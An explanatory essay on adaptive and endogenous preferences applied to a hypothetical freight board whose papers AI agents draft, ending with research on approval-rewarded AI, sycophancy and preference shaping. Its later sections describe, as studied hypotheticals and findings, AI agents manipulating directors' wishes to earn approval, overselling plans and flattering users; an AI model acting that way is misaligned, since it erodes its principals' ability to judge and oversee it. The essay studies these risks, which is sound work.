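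People may accept a draft even after seeing how it misrepresents them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and asked other people to judge the writers by their paragraphs. The writers came across as more opinionated when they used AI. They objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of them. Similarly, a chair who signs a resolution drafted by the agents may know that it overstates her view and like it anyway, so her signature is weak evidence that it matches what she thinks.

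Mor Naaman, a researcher on both co-writing experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Directors could do the same before opening the board paper, which would also leave a record of their initial views.

### Counting only what survives every frame

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to learn from a person's choices even when they conflict. They describe each decision by the set of options $X$ and by an ancillary condition $d$, which is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect how an outside evaluator ranks the options. Frames and anchors are examples. If $C(X,d)$ is what the person chooses, then she unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, when

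$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every admissible } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

She never picks $y$ when she could have $x$, no matter how the question is asked. The evaluator relies on such choices and makes no judgment about her other choices.

The freight company's choice can take the same form as the disease problem. Suppose the board can close eight of its twelve depots, close all twelve now, or borrow heavily, which gives a one-third chance of keeping all twelve and a two-thirds chance of losing them all. One version of the board's paper gives the number of depots the company would keep under each option, and another gives the number it would lose.

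| Options | Vote when the paper counts depots kept | Vote when it counts depots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Close eight, or borrow | Close eight | Borrow |
| Close eight, or close all | Close eight | Close eight |
| Borrow, or close all | Borrow | Borrow |

Suppose also that the board never picks closing all twelve depots when it has all three options. It then unambiguously prefers both of the other plans to closing everything. If the agents closed all twelve, an auditor could call that drift without deciding which frame was right. But she could not tell whether the board would rather close eight or borrow, which is what the directors are arguing about.

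This silence can cover a wide range. Bernheim and Rangel model an anchor as a weight $d$ on one of two goods. As an invented example, let a director divide a budget between depots and everything else so as to maximize

$$\ln y + d \ln z,$$

where $z$ is the number of depots and $y$ is the money left over, measured in depots. If the whole budget would pay for 24 depots, she keeps $24d/(1+d)$ of them. An anchor that sets $d$ at 0.2 leads her to keep four, and one that sets it at 1 leads her to keep all twelve. If both anchors are admissible, the test rejects keeping three depots and accepts any number from four to twelve. If anchors could move $d$ only between 0.5 and 0.6, it would narrow the answer to eight or nine. The method is therefore most informative when framing matters least.

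It also gives no grounds for faulting any vote the board took under an admissible frame. The board passed over every alternative when it voted, so none can be unambiguously better than what it chose. Agents that chose the frame would therefore be safe from criticism as long as the frame was admissible. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any more discerning criterion must sometimes overrule a choice, which here would mean discounting one of the board's votes.

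They would exclude a decision if the person misunderstood her options, and they would accept evidence other than the choice itself, such as a simple test of what she knew. A director would fail such a test if she had read that four depots would stay open but could not say how many would close. If she fully understood both versions and still answered them differently, she would pass the test both times, and it would not resolve the conflict between her answers.

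Choosing the answer that most frames produce does not solve the problem either. Bernheim and Rangel object that a count of frames means little because anyone can add variations, and that a rare frame may be the one that helps people decide best. AI agents could write hundreds of versions of a paper in an afternoon. Each additional admissible version either leaves the criterion unchanged or makes it less decisive, so agents that wanted more freedom would benefit from adding versions.

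The board could vote on which frame to use, but on Bernheim and Rangel's account that vote would be one more choice, with no special authority over the others. It could conflict with a further vote on how to choose frames, and someone would have to word that question too.

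## Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Rewording a question can change a director's immediate answer, but two years of living with the same choices can change what she wants, however the question is worded. If she would now vote to close a depot under every framing of the question, she passes Bernheim and Rangel's test, even if she holds that view only because she has run this company using these papers.

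### Tastes formed by the institutions they judge

An endogenous preference is shaped partly by the institutions and circumstances that people use it to judge. Economists usually evaluate an institution by how well it satisfies people's tastes, and assume those tastes come from elsewhere. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues that markets, firms and schools help form people's tastes, so economists who ignore this can neither predict what an institution will do nor evaluate it coherently.

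Bowles distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in behaviour. An employee who arrives on time because lateness would cost her a bonus has changed only her behaviour. If she is still punctual in her next job, which pays no bonus, her preferences have changed too. By this standard, a freight company director's votes for closures do not show that her preferences have changed. If she also starts recommending closures to a charity she advises, her preferences probably have changed.

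Such a change can happen without anyone intending it. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to picking up an accent, and cites the psychologist Leon Festinger on a factory worker who becomes a foreman. Giving orders clashes with the opinions he held as a worker, so he soon adopts the opinions of other foremen to relieve the discomfort. A director who votes for several closures with misgivings might lose her misgivings in the same way.

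In a 1965 study that Bowles describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people work on sets of tasks for less than four hours. The tasks changed their attitudes on matters ranging from how to organize a work group to the relation between individual and society. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter 2005) reports an experiment in which market competition and anonymity made people less concerned for others. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence in this field would convince a confirmed sceptic.

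### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose instead that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people, and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, broadly understood.

Their best-known example is a person who enjoys good music more the more she hears of it. Her appreciation of music in period $j$ depends on the time she spends listening, $t_j$, and on her skill as a listener, $S_j$, which she has built up by listening in the past:

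$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots).$$

Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of music appreciation and an experienced listener two. As a listener gains experience, the time she needs for each unit falls from an hour to half an hour, so she consumes more units. The function that describes how much she values music stays the same.

After two years of reading cost tables, the freight directors might be quick to judge a saving but still slow to judge what a region loses when its depot closes. Their votes would shift toward savings even though their tastes had not changed. The agents would still have influenced the board by deciding which skills it practised. A few days spent learning about regional service might reverse the shift, but it would not if the directors had stopped caring about the regions.

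Stigler and Becker say that nobody can prove their thesis directly and defend it as the more productive way to do research. An economist can always attribute a changed vote to some skill that nobody measured, so no voting record could refute the thesis. It is more useful to an auditor as a working rule, which is to look for new facts, costs and skills before concluding that a board's wishes have changed.

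### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he expects not to get them, so the fact that he doesn't want them is a poor reason for giving them to somebody else. The social theorist Jon Elster drew this conclusion in his chapter *Sour grapes* (1982), which he developed in a book of the same name the following year.

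An adaptive preference is one that has changed to fit the available options. In Elster's account, wanting what one can't have creates tension, and a drive to relieve it changes the wish. The person doesn't choose this or notice it happening. Several other processes look similar from outside, and Elster distinguishes them by their causes. The table applies his distinctions to a director who once wanted to keep all twelve depots.

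| Process | What happens to the director |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | She stops wanting the depots because no paper has offered a workable way to keep them. |
| Learning | She stops wanting them because an inspection found them unsafe. |
| Character planning | She sees that she is frustrated, and deliberately teaches herself to value the services that remain. |
| Precommitment | She still wants the depots, and has the company sign long leases so that it can't easily close them. |
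| Wishful thinking | She still cares about the customers, but persuades herself that they won't miss the depots. |

The director who signs the leases has few options because of her preferences, whereas the director who adapts has formed her preferences because her options are few. A board can therefore look equally content with a narrow choice in either case.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation, in which someone else sets out to change a person's wants. He draws on the historian Paul Veyne's work on authority in the ancient world. Subjects who glorified their rulers made ruling easier, but Elster doubts that rulers could have produced this attitude on purpose. The subjects adapted because constant frustration would have been unbearable. The directors' wishes could adapt in the same way without any plan by the freight company's agents, as long as the agents kept presenting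 options that never included keeping the depots.

People also tend to adapt too far. They usually come to think less of what they can't have, and may end up wanting less than they could get. If the company could afford four depots but the directors have come to want only two, they may close two unnecessarily.

### Would the wish return?

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning mainly by whether the change in preference reverses. He considers a farm labourer who moves to a city and comes to prefer it. Sending him back to the countryside will restore his old preference if he has merely got used to the city, but will not by itself do so if he has learned what city life is like.

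An auditor could try this on the freight board by giving it a workable plan for keeping all twelve depots. A director whose preferences had adapted should start wanting the depots again, but one who had come to care more about something else, such as cutting the fleet's emissions, should not.

The director who learned that the depots were unsafe is harder to classify. If the new plan includes repairs, she will want the depots back, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that she had adapted, when she wanted safe depots all along. To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to offer her the depots in their unsafe condition.

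Elster recognises that the test can fail in other ways. Addiction can change a preference permanently without teaching the addict anything, and a preference that came from learning can sometimes be reversed. Applying the test to a board raises a further difficulty. If a director cares about emissions because her board papers emphasised the subject for two years, her new preference could be just as durable as one she had reached alone. The test can therefore detect preferences that adapted to the available options, but it can't rule out that a director was influenced in some other way.

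Elster tentatively suggests a second test, which compares rankings. Let $P_1$ stand for what a person strictly prefers when one set of options is available, and $P_2$ for what she strictly prefers when the set has changed. Her preferences meet his condition for autonomy if there are no two options $x$ and $y$ for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x.$$

A fox that gives up on grapes may stop caring whether it gets grapes or raspberries. But if it used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes is no reason to reverse that preference.

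Suppose a director in year one would rather keep all the depots than share them with another carrier, and the option of keeping them then stops appearing in the papers. If she becomes indifferent between the two, she meets the condition. If she comes to strictly prefer sharing, she violates it. In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), the philosopher Luc Bovens also uses the structure of preferences to distinguish character planning from sour grapes. He argues that a person's preferences are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes.

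Learning can also reverse a ranking. A director who has read a bad safety report may reasonably come to prefer sharing to keeping, so an auditor has to rule out new information as the cause before treating a reversal as suspicious. At the freight company, most of that information comes from the agents.

### Evidence on recovery

Six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States, provide the most direct evidence on whether wishes recover. In the main design, described in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* (2020), people took a practice version of a cognitive test. The researchers told half of them, falsely, that they had scored in the bottom 20%, and told the others that they had scored in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they reached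 the top 10% on the real test.

*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) reports that people who thought they had done badly on a test expected less happiness from a top score than the other group did. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. When the researchers then gave everyone a top score, the two groups were equally happy. According to the abstract, the main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

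These participants still valued success, although they had talked it down. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that Elster's test must be run carefully. If an auditor only asked a director how she would feel about keeping the depots, she might dismiss the idea because she thought it was impossible. Presenting a real plan, with a budget and a date, would be a better test because she would be responding to an option she could actually have.

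The experiments are limited evidence about boards. The disappointment was recent, and the researchers measured happiness at getting something, which is different from wanting it or voting for it. The participants also believed they had failed at something, while a director whose board papers leave out an option has not failed at anything.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, examined a situation closer to the board's. In two studies of social and political outcomes for which people were not responsible, they found that people adjusted their judgments of how desirable a future event was. They interpret this as rationalizing the status quo before it arrives. If directors do the same, board papers that treat the closures as inevitable could make them more welcome before any depot shuts.

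Nobody has shown whether a lost preference returns after years. Bowles lists as an open question how long a preference lasts once the setting that produced it is gone. A director who had spent two years without a wish might not regain it, even if the same wish returned within the hour in a laboratory.

### Sen, Nussbaum and their critics

The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live, because people adapt to their circumstances. People in lasting poverty, he wrote, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop hoping for more, so a measure of satisfaction will understate what they lack. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group.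 The widows' answers are about their health, not about what they wanted, and the widows may have misjudged their condition or learned not to complain.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended the argument to wants in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and with no chance of promotion, and who seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum proposes judging a society by whether its people have certain central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health or take part in politics, even if they are content with less.

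Critics reply that this can insult people who are choosing sensibly under constraint. Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that women like Jayamma may be choosing the best of bad options. Taking a poorly paid job when the alternative is no job doesn't show that a woman would refuse a better one. The philosopher Uma Narayan made a related point about veiled women in a religious community in Old Delhi. They disliked some things about the veil and valued others, and they knowingly complied as part of a bargain.

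Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, raise the underlying question of whether to give credence to desires that people endorse on reflection but that result from a subordinate position. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but denies that people who have them are generally incapable of running their own lives. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. She argues that an outsider who suspects such a preference should first find out what trade-off the person is making, and work out with that person what would improve their life.

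Freight directors are not poor or oppressed, but the criticism applies to them. A director who votes for closures only to avoid a worse fallback may want the depots as much as ever. An auditor who told such a director that her preferences had adapted would be wrong, and would miss her real complaint, which is about the options she was given. He should ask her what she was giving up and why. Khader's other criterion helps much less, because there is no agreed account of what it means for a freight company to flourish, and the directors are the people entitled to decide that.

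Adaptation can also be good for people. Sjåstad notes that giving up on a goal is useful if it frees someone to pursue a better and more achievable one. Similarly, a board would not do its job better by regretting every closed depot for ten years.

### What a satisfied board shows

Suppose an auditor measures the directors' satisfaction by dividing the number of depots kept by the number they want.

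| Stage | Depots wanted | Depots kept | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any closures | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Just after eight close | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Two years later, once wishes have adapted | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| After another carrier offers to share depots | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The directors are as satisfied in the third row as in the first, although the company has only a third as many depots. In the last row the company has reopened two depots, but the directors are less satisfied because they have learned that more was possible. An organization that tried to maximize this score would have an incentive to keep the other carrier away from the board.

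Elster discusses a real example from a study of American soldiers in the 1940s. Soldiers in services with good chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion than those in services with poor chances. The sociologist Robert Merton thought frequent promotions had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that frequent promotions may instead have freed soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that the soldiers began to want what they had previously dismissed. He argues that such a release can be worthwhile even if it leaves people less happy, though he admits that new wants are hard to distinguish from unrealistic expectations.

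If the organization determined what the board could get, the board's contentment is weak evidence that the organization is doing what the board wants. Complaints are better evidence of what the board wants. Elster points out that people who want things they can't have are less likely to have fitted their wishes to their options, so a director who keeps asking for something that isn't in the board papers has probably not adapted to what they offer.

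None of this shows that the year-one wish was the right one. The directors who resolved to keep twelve depots already had twelve, and may have been fond of them partly for that reason. If their wishes follow whatever the company has, the first resolution is as much a product of circumstances as the later vote. Elster accepts a similar result for his labourer. If the labourer always prefers the place where he lives, whether city or countryside, his preferences give no reason to move him in either direction.

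## AI systems rewarded for approval they can influence

Principals who have come to want only what their options allow are easier to please, so any AI system rewarded for their approval benefits. Such a system can therefore end up shaping its principals' wishes even if no human or AI intends it.

### Selection without intent

Suppose a supplier sells two versions of a planning agent, each to a hundred boards. They differ only in that version A files regional services under "legacy costs". After two years, A's boards care less about the regions and approve 90% of its plans, while B's boards approve 80%, so the supplier withdraws B. Nobody at the supplier noticed the label, and version A never planned to change anyone's mind.

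Approval rates favour version A over version B because each version writes papers for its own boards, and A has made its directors easier to please. If both versions wrote for the same board, B would benefit from this as much as A, and the approval rates would not favour A. The risk is therefore greatest when one system serves the same principals for years.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar process that requires only fatigue. People who supervise AI agents receive a stream of permission requests, and they approve them faster when tired. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which weakens scrutiny further. Human analysts also feel pressure to please the people they brief, but nobody retrains them on thousands of their superiors' decisions.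 The paper argues that training AI agents on approvals could have this effect, but does not report a system in which it did.

### A model in which wishes can change

In the standard mathematical model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the system's actions change the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, puts the person who does the scoring inside the model. Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

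$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the system can take. $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect her judgment. The rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, both of which depend on what the system does. A person in state of mind $\theta$ scores events by the reward function $R_\theta$. The system can therefore earn a higher score by changing the world or by changing $\theta$.

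In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The system should never show them if it is judged by Bob's original wishes, but always should if it is judged by his later ones. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every set of wishes the person could come to have.

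The same problem can arise at the freight company. Suppose its agents can earn a reward of 6 a year by serving the board's present wish to keep the depots running. Alternatively, they can spend the first year persuading the directors to want the cheapest possible network instead. They would earn nothing that year, then 10 in each later year, judged by the new wish. Each later year would be worth only 2 by the old wish. The agents choose one course at the start and keep to it.

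Over $H$ years, serving the directors' present wish earns $6H$. If the directors score each year by the wishes they hold at the time, shaping their wishes earns $10(H-1)$, which is more than $6H$ when $H$ exceeds 2.5.

| Years counted | Serving the present wish | Shaping, scored by current wishes | Shaping, scored by the first wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 4 |
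| 5 | 30 | 40 | 8 |

From three years on, shaping the principal's wishes scores higher than leaving them alone if the score is based on the principal's current wishes, but it always scores lower if the score is based on their first wish, and that gap grows each year.

### The planning horizon

A system's planning horizon is the number of periods whose rewards it takes into account. Agents have a reason to shape this board if their horizon is three years, but not if it is one or two. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person whose wishes can change permanently. A system that maximizes current approval will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it. At the freight company, the average is 10 with the change and 6 without it.

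A shorter horizon prevents a system from learning, during training, any kind of influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows, but it can encourage influence that raises reward quickly and does harm later. Suppose the agents could oversell their plans, earning 8 in the first year and only 3 a year afterwards, because the directors would stop trusting them. Overselling would earn more than honest service over one year (8 against 6) but less over two (11 against 12). Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which YouTube hoped to reduce by exploring longer horizons.

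With these numbers, only a horizon of exactly two years removes both the incentive to oversell and the incentive to shape the directors' preferences. To choose that horizon, the company would have to know in advance how the directors would respond to each.

An auditor also could not conclude from the scores alone that the shaping is wrong, and would have to find out what happened during the first year. The scores could still be 0, 10 and 2 if the agents had spent that year taking directors to see a cheaper network that served the regions just as well. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

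### Eight ways to decide whose wishes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to be aligned with a person whose wishes can change.

| Notion | Whose wishes count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wishes at each moment score that moment. | Shaping pays whenever the later gains exceed the cost. |
| Final reward | The wishes she ends up with score everything. | Shaping pays even more, because her earlier objections count for nothing. |
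| Initial reward | The wishes she starts with score everything. | The system may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown. |
| Natural-shifts reward | The wishes she would have had without the system score everything. | The system has no reason to help her improve on those wishes, and may still influence her. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her wishes at each moment count, but the system may not alter how they would have developed. | Doing nothing may be the only course allowed. |
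| Myopic reward | Her present wishes score the next step only. | The system is less capable, and quick influence such as clickbait still pays. |
| Privileged reward | One set of wishes, chosen as the correct one, scores everything. | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push her away from it. |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wishes she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction. | Doing nothing may be the only course that passes. |

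Present endorsement is closest to final reward, because the directors who vote in year three judge everything that led up to the vote. If the converted directors retrospectively scored the year of shaping at 10, shaping would outscore honest service even over a single year. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback similar, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

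A system scored by a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his first wish would make him a poet and keep him one, even though this would change his wishes and make him miserable. Scoring by initial wishes can also lock in a change that has already happened. If a system first learns Bob's wishes after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. Asking him again every year may not help, because he would make the same request each time.

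ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, accepts only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every possible set of wishes. This is the "unambiguous desirability" in its name. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, which means that no other acceptable policy is better by one set of wishes and at least as good by the rest. Suppose that without the agents, the freight company would earn 4 a year by either wish, or 12 over three years. Shaping earns only 4 over the three years by the first wish, so it is ruled out. If serving the depots is worth just 1 a year by the new wish, that is ruled out too, and the agents would have to do nothing.

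Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the designer knows every set of wishes the person could have and what would bring each about. Real developers know much less, which makes their problem harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of changing wishes.

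### Sycophancy

The best-documented sign that AI models tend to do what pleases people is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The model's answer moves toward the user's view, which is the opposite of the shaping in the freight example. Sycophantic agents in year one would have told the board that keeping all twelve depots was wise. But agreement can also shape people by making them surer of what they already think.

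Many researchers blame chatbots' sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of bias in the comparisons and proves that it predicts when the reward model will favour agreement over correctness.

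Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often a model sided with the user's stated opinion, flattered people who asked for personal advice, or gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After training on worked examples of good answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

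In these models, then, approval was not the main direct cause, but it may have been an indirect one if the worked examples came from other models that had learned to please. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a model can similarly pick up sycophantic agreement from neutral preference data, depending on which other model generated it. Removing flattering examples from the training data might therefore not prevent sycophancy.

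### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. They called this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

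Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users typically asked the AI to confirm a suspicion or a flattering idea about themselves, the AI agreed, and they built on its answer. Most of these conversations escalated, which shows how agreement can move people well beyond their initial views.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, but the classifiers identified those cases partly by expressions of regret. This suggests that approval falls once people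 notice what has happened to them, and that people who adopt false beliefs often don't notice.

The study confirmed no cases of distorted value judgments among the 1.5 million conversations, though its classifiers flagged some in the rated sample. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such distortion is rare. The method could confirm a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have shifted may never see the shift as a problem.

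The study covered consumer chats, not the work of organizations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. A board paper full of traffic figures might resemble the software conversations, but a vote on what the company owes its regions might not. Directors also have colleagues who can disagree with them. The ratings don't prove that influence caused the approval, since people who want reassurance may give higher ratings anyway. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents distort a board's judgment, but it gives a reason to doubt that the board's approval would reveal the distortion.

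### Training on more than approval

Developers can fairly reply that they no longer train models on approval alone. They also use written principles, feedback from other AI models, and tasks with answers that a computer can check. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, adds that human raters usually judge answers against set criteria, such as truthfulness, rather than just reporting what they like. An agent rewarded for forecasting depot traffic accurately, for example, gets no extra reward for having a board that is easy to please.

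This is a good reply for forecasts. But the scores of OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, show that other kinds of training do not reliably remove the habit of pleasing people.

| Test of sycophancy | After worked examples | After preference training | After training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
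| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The largest increase came after the final stage, which rewarded the model for checkable results rather than anyone's approval. Tülu 3, the only other model with such a stage, barely changed during it.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers the reward model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but a company could not count on such training to correct the problem.

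A company can also start rewarding approval again after the developer has finished. According to Mitchell and colleagues, companies often judge the agents they use by measures such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. The freight company might renew whichever agents got the board to approve the most plans. It can check the agents' traffic forecasts against later traffic, but the board's approval is the easiest score to use for their judgments about how much the regions should matter.

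### What to aim at instead

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for research to distinguish permissible changes in preference from manipulation. They point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. For example, a board might say in year one that it is willing to be persuaded by site visits and audited accounts, but not by papers that leave out the case for the depots.

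Kanwal and Tran turn this idea into five limits on AI influence. A system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values. She should be able to look back on what happened without regret. The system should keep the change in her preferences below a set amount, avoid increasing the factual errors behind them, and preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants.

The test of regret has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the wishes the person ends up with. The budget is a more independent check. Let $\theta_t$ stand for her preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the system's policy, and $\pi_0$ for some reference policy, such as doing very little. If $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the limit is

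$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B.$$

Suppose the freight directors would have given regional service a weight of 0.60 in their decisions, but under the agents' influence they give it 0.55. The formula adds the gap of 0.05 every year, so a budget of 0.20 runs out after four years even if the directors move no further. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a brief one of the same size, whether or not it is an improvement. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance, how large the budget should be, and what to use as the reference. They suggest that the reference in education might be a human tutor. For the freight board, it might be a human planning department, which would also have influenced the directors.

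Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the target for an AI system should be the standards of its role, rather than preferences. For a general assistant, those are the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests.

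Enforcing the ban on manipulation requires deciding which influences are legitimate, and that problem is still unsolved. But some of the other standards apply to the agents' conduct, so an auditor could check them without knowing what the directors want. She could check whether a board paper included the workable options the agents considered and disclosed uncertainty about how much the board valued the regions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. At the freight company, that would include customers and depot staff as well as the seven directors, who might otherwise adopt whatever standards their agents drafted.

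## Ministers, presidents and the agencies that brief them

Ministers and presidents relied on briefings from the organizations they directed long before boards had AI agents to write their papers. Presidents have complained that the people they appoint to run departments end up speaking for those departments. Intelligence analysts have complained that leaders press them to confirm what the leaders already believe. In both cases the principal and the organization come to agree, but this doesn't show that the organization is doing what the principal originally wanted.

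### Appointees who speak for their departments

A cabinet minister is the agent of the president or prime minister who appointed her and the principal of the department she runs. *A Government of Strangers* (Heclo, 1977) uses participants' own words to describe how political appointees in Washington try to gain control of the bureaucracy while senior career officials try to keep its policies going. According to Wikisum's student notes on the book, appointees are supposed to guide and control the executive branch but arrive as strangers and amateurs. The career officials know how the department works, and most of them will still be there when the appointee leaves.

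President Nixon at first trusted his appointees. Lewis (2009) describes how he publicly let cabinet secretaries choose their own subordinates and tried to involve appointees in the White House's work through joint groups. He changed his strategy when this did not make the departments as responsive as he wanted. His adviser John Ehrlichman complained that the appointees went off and married the natives, meaning that they took on the views of their departments. This explanation suited the White House, which could then blame appointees for failures that may have come from the policies.

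Richard Crossman became Britain's housing minister in October 1964. Within days he wrote in his diary that it took effort not to let the civil service take him over, and he compared his office to a padded cell. His officials were extremely deferential, which made their influence harder to resist. Crossman wanted to show the public how government worked, so he had reason to tell the story vividly. But diaries and memoirs may also understate the problem, because a minister who complains of being taken over has not been fully taken over.

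A minister who defends her department may have been appointed because she already agreed with it (selection). She may have discovered that the department was right (learning). She may have come to like her officials and want their respect (social ties), or she may know little except what they tell her (dependence on briefs). The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

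| Explanation | Before taking office | In office | If she gets a rival brief | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | She agrees with the department | No change | No change | No change |
| Learning | She disagrees | She moves toward its view | She moves only if the rival evidence is better | She keeps her new view |
| Social ties | She disagrees | She moves as she gets to know the officials | Little change | She moves back as contact fades |
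| Dependence on briefs | She disagrees | She moves on subjects where the department is her only source | She moves again | She follows her next source |

Researchers who observe ministers only while they are in office can't tell whether the ministers were captured by their departments or already agreed with them. If six out of ten ministers agreed with their departments before they were appointed and seven support them after two years, the net change is one minister, though the second figure alone would look like capture.

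The rival brief is the most useful test, but its results are hard to interpret. A minister who has learned properly will also change her mind if the new brief is better, so the tester has to know which is better.

Reshuffles offer a natural experiment. A prime minister who moves a minister from the health department to the finance ministry is unlikely to have chosen her because she already held both departments' views. If the minister argues for more health spending in the first job and less in the second, selection can't explain both positions. But she may just be doing what each job requires, which in Bowles's terms would be a change in behaviour rather than in preferences.

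### Who moves toward whom

Few studies, if any, have measured appointees' views before and after they joined an agency to see whether they moved toward the agency's position. The nearest evidence is about agency leaders moving toward their principals. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee used surveys from 1964 to 2008 to compare the same 951 leaders of US state agencies before and after elected office changed hands between the parties. Leaders who kept their posts tended to shift their party identification toward that of their new principals. Some may have just given the safer answer, but others may really have changed their allegiance.

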